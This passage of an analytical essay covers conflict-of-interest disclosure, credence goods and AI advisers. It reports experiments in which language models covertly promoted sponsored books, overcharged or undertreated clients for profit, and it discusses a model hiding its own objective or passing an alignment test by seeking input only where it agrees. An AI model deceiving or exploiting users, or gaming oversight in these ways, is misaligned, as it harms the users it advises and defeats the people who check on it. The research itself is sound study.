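
They also suggest borrowing from the way employers screen job applicants. A badly aligned system loses more than a well aligned one when a person overrules its decisions, so a willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of good alignment. They acknowledge that a system could get around this test by asking for input only where it already agrees with the human and keeping quiet about the rest.

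In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Kolt (2025) is more doubtful about the tools that institutions use. He thinks agency law and economics describe the problem well, since an AI agent, like a human agent, has information its user lacks and may not be loyal. But he argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail when an agent makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human could match. He wants new technical and legal arrangements to make AI agents visible and to settle who is liable for them. He also notes that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote before the current kind of AI agent existed and did not discuss the common law of agency.

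*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that anyone who wants to align an AI agent's incentives with their own must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds to the same incentives as a person. A human worker walks around a vase in her path partly because she would mind losing her job, but we don't know of anything that a chatbot would mind losing in the same way.

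In the vase example, law and custom tell the worker what people expect of her and penalize her for ignoring it. I think these two functions separate for language models, which already seem to know much of what people expect, unlike the robot of 2018.

One model correctly stated the norm that a bonus should not be the main consideration, and still recommended the cut. Its reasons may have been good, but it would have faced no consequences if they were bad.

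When an AI adviser's bias comes from a company's instructions, the law can still act against the company, which has money and a reputation to lose. It can also hold a developer responsible for careless training. An objective that nobody intended is harder to deter, because the developer may not know it exists and the model may have nothing at stake.

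## Disclosing conflicts of interest, and how disclosure can backfire

Regulators who find that an adviser has a stake in her advice often let her keep the stake as long as she discloses it to the client. American stock analysts are an example. Around 2000, many banks were recommending companies' shares to the public while trying to win business from the same companies. Daylian Cain reports in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron rated its shares "Buy" or "Strong Buy" less than a month before the company filed for bankruptcy. A few lawsuits and settlements followed, but the main policy response was disclosure. The business channels CNBC and CNNfn, for instance, began to require analysts to declare their conflicts on air, after which they could go on recommending the shares.

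### What disclosure is meant to do

Under a disclosure rule, a dentist would have to tell her patient that she earns more if he gets a filling, and he should then believe her recommendation a little less. If she expects this, she has less to gain from recommending unnecessary fillings, and she may decide that the extra income isn't worth the lost trust. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure rules help, in areas such as health and safety warnings, it is usually because those who must disclose change their behaviour, rather than because readers do.

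The patient has the harder job, because the dentist has disclosed the direction of her bias but not its size. Cain argues that to correct for the conflict, a client would need to know how tempting the adviser finds the money, how much she cares about her profession's standards, and how a stake like hers changes people's judgment. Most people are wrong about the last of these. They imagine an adviser who knowingly lies, so they make too little allowance for one who is sincere but biased.

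Even a client who knows exactly what a source is trying to do may fail to correct for it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as the size of the US population, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $100. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. One group read that the suggestion came from a person trying to make them answer too high, and another that the person wanted them to answer too low. A third group read that the number was random, and a fourth that somebody "may have been trying" to push them one way or another. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the effect did not detectably differ among the four groups.

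### Advisers exaggerate more when clients know

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both advisers and clients in an experiment with jars of coins. They paid 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to play the two roles. Each client saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then guessed how much money it held and could earn up to $5 for a close guess. The adviser, who could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, sent the client a suggested value.

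Some advisers earned more when the client guessed the jar's value accurately. The others had a conflict of interest: they earned more when the client guessed too high, up to $5.50 if the guess was more than $5 over. Half of the conflicted advisers' reports carried a note in large bold type, just under the suggestion, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the client guessed. Every adviser also privately wrote down her own estimate of the jar's value, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much she exaggerated.

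Clients knew very little about the jars, and nearly everyone tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes moved a client closer to the truth. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) therefore used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could judge better, with 261 participants. Clients had a photograph, a map and the basic facts about each house, and advisers also had its tax valuation and the prices of similar houses nearby. Each pair stayed together for four rounds. Advisers who had to disclose their conflict copied out the statement by hand, so clients could hardly miss it.

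The table gives averages from the dissertation, which reports both experiments in full. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the houses sold for about $190,400.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin jars** | | | |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus her private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
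| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| **Houses** | | | |
| Adviser's suggestion | about $204,500 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Suggestion minus her private estimate | $1,142 to $3,840 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Client's guess | about $203,000 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Client's pay per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Clients who knew about the conflict did discount the advice. In the house experiment, they guessed about $25,600 below the suggestion, compared with $11,200 for clients who didn't know. But the suggestions were more than $19,000 higher with disclosure, so the extra discount of about $14,400 was not enough. Clients who knew about the conflict earned over a third less per house than those who didn't.

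In the coin experiment, clients who knew about the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly the true figure, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's general tendency to guess too low. Their individual guesses missed by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 for clients who weren't told. The fall in clients' pay was just short of statistical significance with the coins but significant with the houses. The advisers' gain was uncertain in both experiments. Participants learned the true values in the later rounds of each experiment. This did not noticeably help the clients, though two or three rounds are probably too few to learn much.

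Sunita Sah, who has run many of the later experiments on disclosure, repeated the house-price study. Her advisers also gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflicts of interest. She found little or no sign that disclosure made clients guess higher, discount the advice more or become less accurate. But when she combined her results with the original ones, clients were financially worse off with disclosure.

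*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found the same effect on advisers in a quite different task. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while clients could see only a corner of it. Advisers with a conflict overstated the number by an average of 29 dots when clients didn't know about the conflict and by 92 when they did. So the evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more is fairly strong, at least in games where they can't avoid the conflict. There is weaker evidence that disclosure also costs clients money.

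### Strategic exaggeration and moral licence

One explanation is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser inflates her figure because she expects the client to discount it. The earlier section on cheap talk described the same escalation between a dentist and a patient who keeps adjusting for the dentist's bias. But if exaggerating more would have benefited her, a purely selfish adviser should already have done it before she had to disclose. As Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge, the explanation only makes sense if something was restraining her before then.

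Conscience may restrain a conflicted adviser from favouring herself too much. Most advisers want to help themselves without treating the client too badly, but disclosing a conflict may weaken their sense of obligation because they have warned the client, an effect called moral licence. A dentist who has told a patient about her fee, for example, might feel that the patient can now look after himself.

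The 2011 paper tested the explanations separately. In the test for strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group became more restrained because they thought clients who knew about the conflict would reject obviously inflated advice. The evidence for moral licence was clearer. People judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed her conflict.

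### When disclosure made advice better

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss three examples. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, clients learned after each round how good the advice had been, and advisers could build a reputation. In Church and Kuang's, clients could punish an adviser. Sah's research, some of it with working advisers, found that disclosure reminded advisers of their profession's norms. Their advice improved where the norm was to put clients first and got worse where the norm was to make money.

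Cain and Banker object that lying was too easy to identify in these studies. Koch and Schmidt gave their advisers a very narrow range containing the true value, and many advisers told clients a figure outside it. A client who later saw the range knew that his adviser had lied, so a disclosure in the next round was damning. In the coin experiment, however, an adviser who said $24 might honestly have believed it. Church and Kuang's clients only had to request a punishment, and the software imposed it on any adviser who had given bad advice, whether or not the client could tell that the advice was bad. Church and Kuang acknowledge that this threat would be weaker where bad outcomes could have other causes.

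The objection to Sah's work is similar. In some of her experiments, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, while the financial advisers could plausibly defend either. The medical advisers may have behaved better because of medical norms, or because they had no excuse for giving biased advice. Sah also ran versions in which neither group had an excuse, and disclosure still helped under medical norms. Cain and Banker say this shows only that disclosure reduces deliberate lying.

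Cain has an interest in this dispute because these studies challenge his own results, though the article's disclosure statement lists no conflicts of interest. His distinction is still useful. He and Banker point out that during the opioid crisis, many doctors with ties to the manufacturers could reasonably, or at least plausibly, have believed that the drugs were right for their patients. A disclosure rule can discourage a doctor from prescribing something she knows is wrong, but it does much less if the payments have helped convince her that the prescription is right.

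Feedback and punishment are also hardest to arrange for credence goods such as fillings, where a dentist can make a sincere mistake, or use that possibility as an excuse, just as the advisers could in the coin experiment.

### The burden of disclosure

Clients may also follow advice more often after a disclosure, even though they trust it less. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) had people in Pittsburgh choose one of two dice to roll, each with six small prizes. Die A had the better prizes, including a $20 Amazon voucher, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. An adviser handed each person a form that listed all the prizes and gave her recommendation, then watched them choose. In the conditions with a conflict of interest, the adviser got to roll a die herself only if the person chose die B.

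When the adviser recommended die B without mentioning her stake, 53% of clients chose it. When she had to write on the form that she would get nothing if the client chose die A, 81% chose die B. The clients could read the prize lists, and on average they rated die A as more attractive. Those who received a disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about turning her down. Sah and colleagues call this the burden of disclosure.

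The researchers repeated the experiment with a top prize of $50, mostly on students, to test whether clients had been kind to a stranger because the small prizes meant they gave up little. Disclosure still raised the share of clients who took the worse die on their adviser's recommendation, from 36% to 82%.

The advisers' behaviour in the first experiment is also evidence of moral licence. An adviser whose client had chosen die B could privately choose either die to roll herself. A third of these advisers picked die A when they had not disclosed their stake, compared with 62% when they had. The researchers suggest that advisers who had not disclosed their stake chose die B partly to convince themselves that their advice had been fair, and that those who had disclosed it felt no need to. A difference in the same direction appeared with the higher stakes, but it was too small to rule out chance.

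The pressure on clients seems to have at least two sources. One is the panhandler effect, named after street beggars. Once an adviser has said what she stands to gain, the disclosure works as a request for a favour, which is awkward to refuse face to face. The other is insinuation anxiety, the fear of insulting the adviser. If a doctor has just told a patient that she earns a fee for referring people to a drug trial, his refusal to join can look like an accusation, even if he is only being cautious.

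*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) reports an experiment on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A professionally dressed man offered more than 250 passengers $5 to fill in a survey. Afterwards they could take the $5 or enter a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average below $5. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery, compared with 20% when he recommended it. When he also disclosed that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, even though they trusted him less. Insinuation anxiety is the worry that rejecting advice will signal distrust of the adviser. In related experiments, it appeared whether the law required the disclosure or the adviser volunteered it, and whether the conflict was large or small.

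This pressure is weaker when clients learn about the conflict from someone other than the adviser, or when they can reconsider after the adviser has left. Sah and colleagues repeated the dice experiment with the disclosure written on the client's own instructions, and asked clients not to mention it to the adviser. Of the clients told to take die B, 52% did so, compared with 84% when the adviser disclosed the stake. Trust was about the same in both groups. In another version, clients could change their minds after the adviser had left, and the share choosing die B fell from 88% to 50%. A patient could likewise decide at home instead of in front of the doctor.

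But these remedies may only undo the harm that disclosure causes. After a private disclosure, 52% of clients took the worse die on the advice of someone they knew would gain from it, almost the same as the 53% who followed the advice without any disclosure in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and slightly different prizes.

### When an admission of bias increases trust

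Disclosure does not always reduce trust. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) examined more than 250 consultations at four US veterans' hospitals in which a surgeon told a man that he had early prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation gave similar five-year survival, and specialists tend to prefer the treatment they provide. Some surgeons told their patients about their own bias towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of those patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other patients. The two groups' preferences had not differed significantly before the consultation.

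The 45-point gap in the hospitals may have other causes, because surgeons chose whether to mention their bias. Those who mentioned it might also have been keener on surgery, or had patients who were better suited to it. The researchers therefore ran a randomised experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. Of those who heard him admit the bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of the others. This 9-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of admitting the bias than the hospital gap.

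The men who heard the surgeon admit his bias trusted his expertise more. That is not very surprising, since the admission, taken from a real consultation, was also a claim to expertise. He said, in part, that as a surgeon he knew more about surgery than radiation. Many real disclosures have this double meaning, because companies tend to pay prominent doctors as consultants, and a patient may take the payment as a sign of standing.

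Blog readers can also take disclosure as a sign of expertise. In Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, people aged 18 to 24 read a favourable post about an apartment-listing website. Some versions stated in large bold type that the website had paid the blogger for the review. Readers of those versions were more willing to follow her advice and thought her more expert, yet fewer than half could recall the disclosure. When the researchers asked readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, the post became less persuasive, but it was often no less persuasive than the version without a disclosure.

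### Disclosure to real patients

The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 created a public register of what drug and device companies give doctors, down to amounts of about $10. Because a third party discloses the payments, a patient can learn about them without an awkward conversation, but has to look them up. Hwong, Sah and Lehmann found in 2017 that only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website where the news organisation ProPublica publishes such payments.

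Sah and other researchers then ran a randomised trial at the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital in Ohio, with just over 1,900 patients whose doctors had financial ties to industry worth at least $20,000. Before their appointment, some patients received a letter disclosing these ties and explaining their possible risks and benefits. The letter came from the hospital, so it avoided most of the social pressure found in the laboratory, and patients had time to think about it.

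In a survey after the appointment, 57% of patients who had received the letter knew about their doctor's ties, which is a good result for one letter. But recipients trusted the doctor and the hospital about as much as patients who had received no letter, and they were no more likely to cancel or miss the appointment. The trial was large enough to detect small differences in trust. Of those who remembered the letter, only 6% said it had changed their opinion of their doctor.

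Perhaps patients don't want to think badly of a doctor they need. Research from 1998 that Cain cites found that many people accept that payments may influence doctors in general, but few can imagine them influencing their own. A patient who is ill and has waited weeks for an appointment also has little use for a reason to distrust his doctor unless he can easily see another one. Some patients may also have considered the payments and reasonably decided they did not matter. The trial measured how patients reacted to their doctors, so it can't show whether the letters changed what the doctors prescribed.

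### Conflicts the adviser can refuse

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers assigned the conflict to the adviser, who could only disclose it or keep quiet. Outside the laboratory, a doctor can decline a consulting contract. When Sah and Loewenstein let advisers in the dots experiment choose whether to have a conflict, disclosure worked much better.

Each adviser could choose to earn $5 if the client's estimate was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted scheme, compared with 33% of advisers who knew that the client would see their choice. Average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 dots too high with it, and the share of clients who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%. In their first experiment, the same researchers had assigned the conflict, and disclosure appeared to reduce that share from 27%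 to 13%.

The advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, while those who accepted it earned $3.33. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons, so they were not just betting that clients would trust them more. Disclosure probably made them think about how their choice would look to the client and to themselves. Those who accepted the conflict did not give noticeably more biased advice when they had to disclose it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that advisers find it harder to feel licensed to give biased advice when they have chosen the conflict than when it was forced on them.

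Voluntary disclosure also made advisers less likely to accept a conflict. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when clients would not learn about it, 16% when disclosure was compulsory, and 23% when advisers could decide whether to disclose. But clients in the voluntary version also learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. A real patient may not notice that his doctor hasn't mentioned her consulting work, in which case she loses nothing by staying silent.

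Competition may have some of the same effect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict worse and may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients.

Requiring dentists to disclose that they are paid for each filling therefore does little good if every dentist is paid that way. Requiring a dentist to disclose a free holiday from a manufacturer is more likely to help, as long as she knows when she accepts it that her patients will find out.

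### A chatbot that sells books

Companies already have to label most advertising, so the obvious first safeguard for a chatbot with sponsors is to label what it promotes. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested such labels on 2,012 American readers of e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored".

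Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot also showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In a second, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose those books. In a third, they gave it the same instruction but warned participants that it would promote some of the books, and labeled each of those "Sponsored". In a fourth, they gave no warning or labels and instructed the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

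The last column of the table shows how well participants identified the promotion, measured as the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
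| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format made little difference by itself. The instruction to persuade had a very large effect, and the warning and labels reduced it by only 5.7 percentage points. That reduction was not statistically significant, but given the margins of error, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The researchers also collected the labelled and unlabelled data about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book, compared with about a fifth by chance.

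The chatbot's methods help explain this. The models praised the sponsored books and matched them to the reader's tastes, but the tactics most closely associated with success were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. A label on a sponsored book does not show readers that the chatbot has undersold the others. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot was telling them. When the researchers later explained the whole experiment and again offered participants $1 in place of their book, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in the labelled and unlabelled groups alike, so participants in the labelled group evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

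The stakes were low, and following the chatbot was not clearly a mistake. A randomly sponsored novel may be as enjoyable as any other, whereas die B was worse than die A by almost everyone's standards. Before the explanation, people whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep their book as people who had used the search page. The experiment therefore shows that labels fail to remove a chatbot's influence, but it doesn't show that the influence left these readers worse off. The same influence might harm people choosing a pension or a course of treatment, because the sponsor's product could be much worse than the alternative.

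### Which of these effects need a person

Disclosure pressures a client to follow the advice only if he cares what the adviser thinks of him or whether she gets her bonus. A chatbot has no bonus to lose, and its user can read the advice and decide alone, like the clients who could change their minds after the adviser had left. The pressure is therefore probably weaker, though some people may be polite even to a chatbot. The book experiment showed no sign of it, since the warning did not make people choose sponsored books more often. But that warning came from the researchers, and third-party disclosure reduces the pressure with human advisers too. To test whether the result was due to the chatbot or to the source of the warning, someone would have to let the chatbot disclose the stake itself.

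Other problems on the client's side don't depend on meeting the adviser. The suggested number still affected the answers of students who had read that someone was trying to mislead them, though they never met that person. Clients can also still take disclosure as a sign of quality. In the labelled version of the book experiment, the models occasionally presented a book's sponsorship as a reason to think well of it, much like the case of the surgeon whose bias came with expertise.

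On the adviser's side, moral licence requires a conscience that disclosure can relieve, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything comparable. Strategic exaggeration requires only a goal and a prediction that the client will discount the advice, so a model rewarded for sales could learn to exaggerate more whenever a label appeared. The models in the book experiment used nearly the same tactics with and without labels, but they were instructed to persuade in both cases, so they were hardly holding back even without labels. In the study of chief executives' bonuses described earlier, asking models to name any conflicts before advising slightly reduced the bias, if it had any effect, whereas disclosure has been found to increase bias in people.

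The most useful effect of disclosure is that advisers refuse conflicts they would have to admit. An AI model can't turn down a sponsor, but the company that deploys it can, and a company that has to tell users about every sponsor may accept fewer. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers seem to have refused mostly because they didn't want to be, or look, biased. A company might instead weigh the lost trust against the advertising revenue and keep the sponsors, especially if labels reduce sales as little as they did in the book experiment.

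### What an AI adviser could disclose

A company that has instructed its chatbot to favour a sponsor can name the sponsor and publish the instructions. Displaying this information on the website would be better than relying on the chatbot to mention it, because the models' responses in the flight-booking experiment often omitted that an airline was a sponsor.

A bias that comes from training is harder to disclose. If a developer states that it trained a model on users' approval, users can't tell from that which way to correct the model's advice. A dental patient who dreads the drill may need to lean more towards treatment than the model suggests, while one who worries about decay may need to lean less. Human institutions already produce disclosures this vague. Cain quotes the brokerage Charles Schwab's disclosure that the firm, its staff or its consultants may have holdings in the companies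 it discussed. That covers almost every possibility, so readers can't tell how to adjust for the bias.

A model that is hiding an objective of its own can claim to have no conflict of interest. An honest model would make the same claim, so the claim does not distinguish the two. A doctor could also falsely deny a conflict, but the company that pays her records the payments in its accounts, so the public register does not have to rely on her honesty. There is no equivalent record of what a model is trying to achieve.

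A developer could instead publish the results of tests that change only who benefits from the advice, like those in the study of executives' bonuses. Unlike a dentist's disclosure of her fee, these results would show users roughly how large the bias is for the stakes tested.

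## Overtreatment when the expert both diagnoses and sells

Disclosure doesn't change how a dentist is paid. She still examines the tooth, decides what it needs and sells the treatment, so her temptation to overtreat depends on how much more she earns from a filling than from telling the patient to brush. Economists have worked out which rules and prices would make honest advice as profitable as dishonest advice.

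Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence good" in 1973, in an article on fraud by experts. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three kinds of fraud. A mechanic overtreats if she replaces an engine that only needed an adjustment. She undertreats if she makes the adjustment when the car needed a new engine, so the client pays and the car still doesn't run. She overcharges if she makes the adjustment and bills for a new engine. Overtreatment and undertreatment waste parts and labour. Overcharging only moves money from the client to the mechanic, though fear of it may keep clients away.

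### When honesty costs the expert nothing

Suppose a minor repair costs the mechanic 2 and sells for 5, while a major repair costs her 6 and sells for 12. Her mark-up, the difference between price and cost, is 3 on the minor repair and 6 on the major one, so she gains an extra 3 by selling a major repair to a client who needs a minor one. If the major repair sells for 9, she earns 3 either way. If it sells for 8, she earns only 2 on it and has a reason to do minor repairs on cars that need major ones. Her advice is financially neutral only when the mark-ups are equal.

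Equal mark-ups don't help if the mechanic can bill for work she hasn't done. With the major repair priced at 9, she could do the minor one at a cost of 2, charge 9 and earn 7. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore combine equal mark-ups with verifiability, meaning the client can see which repair he received, though not whether he needed it. Verifiability prevents her from charging for work she hasn't done, and equal mark-ups then remove the gain from overtreatment and undertreatment. In theory, mechanics will choose equal mark-ups without a regulator, because clients who understand mark-ups will pay more at a garage that has no reason to cheat them.

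In this theory, liability means that the expert must solve the client's problem, which rules out undertreatment by definition. If the client can't see which repair he received, the mechanic also has no reason to overtreat, because she can bill for a major repair without doing one. At the original prices, that earns her 10, compared with 6 for doing the unnecessary work. She will always charge the price of a major repair and clients will expect it, so in effect they pay a flat fee for a working car.

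In theory, then, either liability or verifiability is enough, and the client doesn't need to know the mechanic's motives. With verifiability, though, he needs to know her costs to tell whether the mark-ups are equal. The theory also assumes that a mechanic who earns the same either way will choose the right repair.

### The 2011 experiment

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students. Each group had four experts and four clients, who played 16 rounds. In each round, a client was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem, and solving it was worth 10 to him. As in the example above, the minor repair cost the expert 2 and the major one 6, but she set her own prices. A client who disliked the prices could walk away with 1.6. If he stayed, the expert learned which repair he needed, then chose which repair to provide and which price to charge.

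The researchers ran 16 versions, one for each combination of four features: liability, verifiability, clients' ability to recognise experts from earlier rounds, and clients' freedom to choose among the four experts. The software enforced liability and verifiability by removing the forbidden options. The table shows the results for the versions in which clients could neither recognise nor choose experts.

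| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | impossible | 75% | impossible |
| Client's average earnings per round | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

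Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, although clients paid somewhat higher prices for it. Verifiability barely helped. Without liability, clients earned less on average than the 1.6 they could have earned by walking away.

Verifiability seems to have failed partly because experts posted the same mark-up on both repairs only about 4% of the time. They most often chose prices of 6 for the minor repair and 8 for the major one. These prices would split the gains evenly between an honest expert and the customer, but the expert earned 4 on a minor repair and only 2 on a major one, and many experts undertreated.

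Equal mark-ups did not reliably produce honest treatment. Experts who posted them under verifiability overtreated 40% of the clients who needed a minor repair. The most common such prices were 4 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one. The expert earned 2 either way, but the client earned 6 from a minor repair and only 2 from an unnecessary major one. An expert who disliked earning less than her client could therefore overtreat him to make their earnings equal, at no cost to herself. So few experts posted equal mark-ups that the 40% is probably based on only about ten repairs. But in a companion study where the researchers set the prices, most experts also seemed to care about how their earnings compared with the client's, or about the client's earnings themselves. Equal mark-ups remove the expert's financial reason to prefer one repair over the other, so her other motives decide which one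 she provides.

Some of those motives favour the client. With neither rule in force, 27% of experts provided the right repair in all 16 rounds.

When neither rule applied, letting clients recognise experts raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%. It did not reduce undertreatment, and clients still earned less than if they had refused to trade. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that experts' chance to build a reputation may have made clients too trusting. But clients could remember only their own experiences, and a client with a minor problem could not discover that an expert undertreated major ones.

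Letting clients choose among experts lowered prices by about 2 and increased trade in every version. With neither rule, though, experts undertreated 73% of the clients who needed a major repair, and the group achieved only 13% of the possible gains. With liability, competition raised clients' earnings from 2.12 to 4.56 per round. Competition helped most when the rules already guaranteed a working repair, so clients could safely choose on price.

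### Dentists and taxi drivers

Overtreatment was rare in the laboratory but seems to be the larger problem in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several reasons. Doctors often can't set their own prices, and the prices they're given may make the bigger treatment more profitable. Diagnoses are uncertain, so doctors who are liable for undertreatment have a reason to overtreat. Insured patients also have less reason to worry about the bill.

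The two rules are also harder to enforce outside a computer game. In their survey *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) point out that a court can hardly verify whether a patient still has a headache. A repaired car may break down for an unrelated reason, and a mechanic who shows her client the old parts may have taken them from another car.

In the Swiss study described at the start, the 50 dentists who recommended unnecessary treatment quoted an average of 535 Swiss francs, about $550. Gottschalk and colleagues found that although these dentists had all seen the same X-ray, they proposed between one and six fillings each, in 13 different teeth across the group. This disagreement suggests that poor judgment played a part as well as money, since a dentist who only wanted to sell a filling could have pointed to the one visible cavity.

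Dentists with more free time recommended more unnecessary work. Each extra day that a patient had to wait for an appointment lowered the chance of an unnecessary recommendation by more than a percentage point. This makes sense if a filling costs a dentist very little when she would otherwise be idle. It also makes equal mark-ups harder to achieve, because her real cost depends on how busy she is, and Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that anyone could equalise mark-ups across all treatments anyway. But the link with free time doesn't prove that idleness causes overtreatment, because patients may avoid bad dentists, who would then have more free appointments.

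On some visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website that would give him another diagnosis. This made no significant difference to the recommendations.

The best evidence that experts exploit clients' ignorance comes from taxis in Athens. Kerschbamer, Sutter and two colleagues sent undercover passengers on 348 rides. Three passengers at a time took separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination and recorded their routes by GPS. One acted as a local, one said in Greek that he didn't know the city, and one said the same in English. Drivers took both kinds of outsider on longer detours, adding about 5% to the trip. A detour is overtreatment because the passenger arrives but pays for distance he didn't need.

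Overcharging followed a different pattern. Drivers overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek passengers on 6%. Fares are the same throughout Greece, so a Greek visitor would probably know them and a foreigner might not. Drivers seem to have chosen the kind of fraud each passenger was unlikely to notice. Still, 77% of foreigners paid the correct fare for the route taken, even though the driver would probably never see them again.

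### An AI model as the expert

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) put a language model into the same market. He kept the costs and values from the 2011 study but had four experts compete for four clients in a single round. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set prices and chose treatments on behalf of a person who would receive the earnings, which it was instructed to maximise. The clients were people playing for real money, and in a parallel experiment the experts were also people.

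With neither rule, 66% of clients approached a human expert, while 44 to 50% approached an AI expert, depending on what data the model had received about earlier games. Under liability, 77 or 78% of clients approached the expert in every version, human or AI.

The clients' caution was justified. With neither rule in force, the AI expert did the minor repair for everyone and charged the major price. Only 15 to 20% of human experts overcharged, and about 30% meant to cheat at least one client in some way. A group of four clients earned 7.4 in total with human experts, but with AI experts they earned 3.6 in one version and slightly below zero in the other two. Erlei told the model to care only about its earnings and gave the human experts no such instruction, so these results don't show that the model is naturally less honest than people.

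Equal mark-ups were not enough to produce good advice from the model or from some human experts. When the model had data from games between people and clients could verify the repair, it posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave equal mark-ups. Clients approached it as often as they approached human experts. It then did the minor repair for every client, including those who needed a major one, although it would have earned 2 from either repair. Some human experts in 2011 had made the opposite mistake at the same prices, doing unnecessary major repairs.

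### Language models on both sides

Erlei also ran simulations in which the same model played all eight roles. Every client approached an expert in markets with liability, and none did in markets without it. Experts told to maximise their own earnings cheated when they could, and so did experts given no objective.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1 and added markets that lasted 16 rounds. In a single round with neither rule, clients again stayed out of the market unless experts were instructed to maximise the combined earnings of expert and client. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all clients entered the market, but experts with selfish instructions still undertreated almost every client they could. The AI clients responded to low prices and largely ignored the mark-ups, which were a warning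 sign.

Being able to recognise experts did not reliably protect the AI clients. With selfish experts, the four clients in a market earned an average total of $160 over 16 rounds when they could not recognise the experts, but only $55 when they could, about half of what they would have had by staying out of the market. With experts that had no stated objective, clients earned $184 with recognition and $103 without it. Each figure averages only 15 markets, and the two effects point in opposite directions, so I would not draw a general lesson about reputation from them.

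The prompts may also have encouraged cheating. Both studies called the participants Player A and Player B and told the models to find a strategy for the game. Where there was no liability, the prompts reminded the experts that they had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem. A model acting as a dentist's assistant might behave better. The effect of changing the objective is more informative than the overall rate of fraud, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

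### An objective the client can read

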